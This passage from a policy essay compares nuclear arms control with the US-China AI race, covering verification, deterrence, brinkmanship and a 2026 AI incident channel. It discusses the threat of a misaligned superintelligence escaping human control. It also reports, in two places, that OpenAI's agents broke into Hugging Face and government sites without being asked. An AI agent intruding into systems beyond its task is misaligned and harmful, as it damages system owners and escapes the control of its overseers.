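| **Can rivals count capability?** | Missiles, fairly well | Only if the owner reveals it | Hardly at all | Chips fairly well, software badly |
| **Who decides?** | Two heads of government | Leaders beforehand, then a computer | A government, relying on its scientists | Mostly companies |
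| **Everyday benefits** | None | None | None until later | Large, and already on sale |
| **Do people agree on the danger?** | Yes | Yes | Not at first, then a calculation settled it | No |

### Disaster from use and disaster from building

Nuclear weapons destroy cities only if someone fires them, so arms control can be quite loose and still be worth having. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their missiles in 1972, each kept more than enough to destroy the other. A treaty that allowed each side even one misaligned superintelligence would be worthless, because that system could cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon.

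This contrast depends on misalignment. Someone who expects a superintelligence to obey its owner can treat it as a very powerful weapon, to which much of nuclear strategy applies. Most of the harm from today's AI comes from people misusing it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of an AI race: a rival might get ahead, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the technology. They think only loss of control is new. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself in charge of all the others, but a superintelligence that escaped control might take that position instead. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, makes a similar point. During the Cold War people feared that a doomsday device might go off by accident, but it was a crude object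 with no will of its own. Governments could keep nuclear weapons safe by controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, but with AI they may also have to control a system that can outwit them.

The claim that this danger is new holds for arms races between states, since no earlier one risked creating something that could outwit and kill its builders. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere is a partial precedent. The builders would have killed themselves along with everyone else, but through a physical reaction rather than an opponent that could outwit them.

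Nuclear weapons and AI differ less in who would suffer from a catastrophe. A large nuclear war could starve billions of people in countries outside the conflict, so bystanders have always had reason to object to nuclear brinkmanship too.

### What rivals can see

In September 1949, American weather aircraft carrying special paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. Even then, according to a Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials didn't believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence. The essay argues that there will probably be no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Each side may be unable to tell when the other has achieved it, and may take some time to realise that it has done so itself.

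Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments can only guess at their rivals' progress. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger because it makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument holds only if everyone can recognise AGI when it arrives and the racers are open with one another. The Modern War Institute gives reasons to doubt that AGI's arrival would be so recognisable, and competition makes openness unlikely.

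Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting". Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that it was ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. Both might then expect to win a war, which makes war more likely.

Many proposals therefore treat chips as the uranium of AI. Hatz, who reviewed research comparing the two fields, reports two limits to this idea. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. And once a developer has trained a model, a thief can copy it, which has no real nuclear parallel. Someone who stole a bomb design still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, while someone who stole a trained model would need only enough chips to run it.

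### Who decides, and what they would give up

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Gibbons compares this power to that of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who can decide to release a model that others might eventually use to harm millions of people, for instance by making a biological weapon. She thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, but she finds this one helpful because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

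Requiring a second person's approval would help less in an AI company than in a nuclear launch. A president with a secure second strike loses little by waiting an hour or a year, but an AI company that waits can fall behind in weeks, and everyone whose approval it needs may be under the same pressure. Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the danger in 1962 by agreeing with each other, but if Trump and Xi signed an agreement about AI, they would still have to make a dozen companies obey it.

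They would also be asking people to give up something useful. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that physicists explained fission in 1939 and the first bomb followed in little more than five years, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. AI has developed in the opposite order, with hundreds of millions of people using it for work and homework before anyone has built the dangerous version. Hardly anyone outside the arms industry notices when a government scraps a missile, but slowing AI could delay medicines and cost investors a fortune, so there will always be respectable reasons not to do it.

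It also makes arms control harder to design. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that inspectors could not check military AI without prying into a country's economy, because soldiers and civilians use much the same systems. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware. This could help prevent a war between AI-equipped armies, but it would do nothing about a civilian system that escaped control.

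Hiroshima convinced everyone that atomic bombs were dangerous, but there has been no comparable event for AI. In Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same summit, Xi called for the US and China to work together to keep AI under human control, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports.

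### Risk as an instrument and risk as a by-product

During the Cuban missile crisis, the danger was useful to Kennedy because he needed Khrushchev to see that ships, submarines and frightened officers might start a war that neither leader wanted. An AI developer, by contrast, gains nothing from the chance that its system will escape. If somebody solved alignment tomorrow, the developer would welcome it and probably build faster.

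The nuclear arms race also produced unwanted risk of this kind. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The public did not see his report until 2013. The danger could not frighten the Soviet Union into concessions, and it would have alarmed Americans, so officials had good reason to keep quiet about it.

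So one should read the two kinds of actor's statements about risk differently. A government practising brinkmanship may exaggerate the risk because it wants its rival to notice it, while a company racing to build AI is tempted to play the risk down because it has to reassure customers, regulators and its own staff.

AI companies complicate this, because their leaders talk about extinction more than almost anyone. VOA reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, who helped to devise MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Such statements may be sincere, but they can also attract worried researchers, support a call for new laws or make the product sound impressive. A company risks little by saying that superintelligence might kill everyone some day, and a great deal by saying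 that the model it is releasing next month might. Companies are therefore most tempted to play down the risks of imminent releases, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about. This is a good argument for putting independent evaluators inside the companies.

A rival's withdrawal also removes less of the danger in an AI race than in a nuclear crisis. Once Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, both countries could call off their forces, and most of the danger went away. If China gave up on superintelligence, the American companies would still have to build theirs safely. In the earlier example of a second developer entering the race, the chance of disaster rose from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, so persuading that rival to quit would remove only three-fifths of the danger.

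In an AI race, nobody sets the level of risk. It is the sum of many small decisions, such as shortening a test or putting off the investigation of a warning, and perhaps no leader knows the total. In a nuclear crisis, by contrast, each leader watches the danger grow and can give way when it passes his critical risk, the most he will accept.

### When refusing to slow down is brinkmanship

Some conduct in the AI race looks like brinkmanship. American officials say they can't slow down because China won't, and companies say the same about one another. Each keeps adding to a danger they all share and would like somebody else to stop first.

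The refusal would be brinkmanship if Washington hoped that the prospect of an unsafe American superintelligence would frighten Beijing into an agreement. For that to work, Chinese leaders would have to fear the same disaster. They would also have to believe that the United States would stop once they agreed, just as Schelling's box with the roulette wheel has to switch off when the enemy complies. American policy meets neither condition well. Trump undercuts the threat by saying the technology is almost completely good, and his government has said that it means to win, so China would lose the race if it held back.

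Most refusals to slow down are therefore better described as ordinary racing than as brinkmanship. A company that sincerely says it would pause if every rival did is closer to a hunter in a Stag Hunt, who will cooperate if the others do. It becomes a brinkman if it could safely pause first but refuses because it expects the growing danger to make its rivals accept a deal that suits it.

MAIM's ladder of sabotage, which raises a shared risk step by step, fits much better. So does a crisis that Ferguson imagines over Taiwan and its chip factories. Without invading, China could announce that it was now collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports, and the United States would have to accept this or start a fight at sea. Like Kennedy's quarantine, this would be a modest first step that made the other side decide whether to escalate. The danger being manipulated, though, would be nuclear war,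 with AI chips as the prize.

Ferguson thinks a crisis of this kind is much closer than most experts assume. He reasons that Xi has to fear an American cyberattack while China is behind, and that the danger grows the longer Xi waits, but he is inferring the thoughts of one very secretive man. At the summit in November Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that Beijing sees friendship with Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls on chips. A warm welcome commits Xi to little, but for now China seems to be trying to get its chips by negotiating.

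### Whether the analogy is any use

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that most critics of the comparison misunderstand its purpose. Few of the scholars who draw these lessons want to copy a nuclear institution exactly. They use nuclear history for its vocabulary, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. For example, between 1944 and 1951 leading officials discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so proposing the same for AI is at least not absurd.

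Toby Ord studied the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies had penetrated it. He concluded that an AI project with equally good security would still leak its main ideas, and that nobody should put off safety research in the hope of a long lead at the end. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of the American lead on safety.

Researchers have also combined nuclear models with other kinds. Hatz describes one that adds features of a patent race, in which being first matters and nobody knows how close their rivals are. In this model, spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. A purely nuclear model would probably have missed this effect, because states don't make missiles safer in order to launch them sooner.

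Hatz's defence of the analogy is convincing for its use in scholarship. But she included only works that use nuclear history to derive lessons for AI, so her sample was unlikely to include people who think there are no such lessons. And politicians don't use the analogy the way she recommends. An energy secretary who calls the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" is invoking the project's urgency and its good outcome for the side that got the bomb first, and is unlikely to mention Ord's finding about spies. Hatz also notes that AI is changing so fast that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the current one.

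### Could superintelligence defeat a second strike?

The analogy matters most for what happens to the country that loses the AI race. If a country without superintelligence could still destroy its rival's cities, it would have much less to fear from coming second. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country in this position could still do so.

He begins with North Korea, which has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and 2 per cent as many as China. Before 1945, such a country could not have held out against a determined great power without a strong ally. Now nobody dares to invade it. In his view, nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions of the kind Powell describes. AI could give its owner far more wealth and a far better army, but the owner would still have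 to win the auction.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the owner of an advanced AI would need to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse them. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even against a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or hide nuclear torpedoes on the seabed. Andrew Lim suggested to Fearon that if AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could keep their missile submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

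Suppose an attacker must destroy 300 launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is only about 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there is about one chance in four that at least one survives.

The contrary view is strongest where the chances are not independent. A flaw in the software that carries launch orders could disable every launcher at once, and AI is already good at finding such flaws. Fearon replies that such an attack would probably disable the launchers only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. A superintelligence might also find submarines by their wakes or by tiny changes in water temperature. The Modern War Institute takes this possibility seriously but expects AI to help hide submarines as well as find them, for example by steering drones that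 imitate a submarine.

The speed of AI-driven progress could be a bigger problem for Fearon's argument. His countermeasures take time, and Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a rival would make fifty years of progress while the defender spent five years building new submarines. Fearon thinks an attacker would be slow too, because it would have to turn its AI's ideas into factories, weapons and trained crews. Smuggled bombs and decoys are also much quicker to arrange than submarines. On balance, he seems right that no government could be confident that a disarming strike would succeed, though it is less clear that its rival would feel safe.

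Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the engineering. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a government might attack because it feared losing its deterrent, even if that fear was unfounded. Rendall and colleagues likewise think unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. The countermeasures are also dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city can go off by accident, and a government afraid of losing touch with its forces may automate them. The Modern War Institute reports that in 2022 North Korea declared it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

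Fearon also considers the reply that a superintelligence could do things nobody can imagine, such as controlling the minds of generals. He answers that if we may assume any power we like, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such research at once. Racing to get there first would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with powers like that. This argument works well against people who want to race, but less well against MIRI, which would happily accept its first half. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, and nuclear deterrence would be little help against them because a superintelligence has no cities to lose.

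### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Moscow and Washington could take many hours to send, decode and translate. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled that a Western Union messenger came on a bicycle to collect his telegrams. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used a pair of teleprinters because typed messages are harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters.

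The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson could give this assurance because he knew where his aircraft were going and why.

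On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree on inspections, so they left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop the arms race. Both superpowers tested more after signing than before, France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by 1986.

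Its example is still encouraging for AI, because two governments that deeply distrusted each other gave up something dangerous without letting in inspectors. This worked because they chose an activity that was easy to see and that neither needed much. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a limit on the largest clusters of chips. Outsiders can see a huge data centre and estimate the power it uses, but they can't see what it is running, and both countries in the AI race badly want the chips. However, one of the works that Hatz reviews argues that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

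### Détente before China catches up

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to go much further and negotiate a détente based on AI arms control. He thinks easing the race between the superpowers would make the race between companies less ruthless. Under his proposal, the companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two governments would keep other countries and groups from obtaining models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that found serious flaws, some decades old, in software that much of the world relies on.

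These measures are aimed mainly at misuse. They would do less about the danger that Rendall and colleagues call new, because a company could keep a misaligned system off the market and still lose control of it in its own data centre.

Ferguson's argument about timing is more original. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up, which took until the 1970s. Ferguson thinks China should want to talk now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz summarises, draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it was behind, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. On their view, a country that is behind will see any limit as an attempt to keep it there. Global Times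 interpreted Amodei's proposal that way. China might accept limits sooner if they came with more access to chips, but the American government has been moving towards less access.

### The channel of September 2026

The two governments have so far agreed on something closer to the hotline. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China published almost the same words the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese wrote "AI".

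Such a channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to Veja. If they did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. But the president would have to rely for that explanation on a company that might not yet have noticed what its agents were doing, whereas Johnson could ask his own navy where its aircraft were.

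Progress since September has been modest. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reports. Veja reported that day that the two governments still had to settle the details of the channel in the following days, and it is unclear whether they have. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

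The clearest result of the summit was the understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA points out that the leaders did not put this in any written statement, and the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's interview with CNBC. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, which operations count as major or how much a human would have to do. An officer who spent ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets might satisfy the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

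The planned exchange of methods for testing models may also be difficult. Jeffrey Ding, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that rivals could share simple ideas fairly easily, but that sharing complicated ones required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them risked giving away secrets. AI testing methods are likely to be among the complicated ones. For example, a good test for dangerous hacking abilities would also show the other side how to measure its own progress in hacking.

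The AI incident channel was only eight weeks old at the Shenzhen meeting, and the 1963 hotline took ten weeks to go from agreement to operation, so it would be unfair to call the channel late. But the engineers in 1963 only had to connect two capitals whose leaders already knew what they would want to discuss. Washington and Beijing still have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and then get their companies to report one in time.
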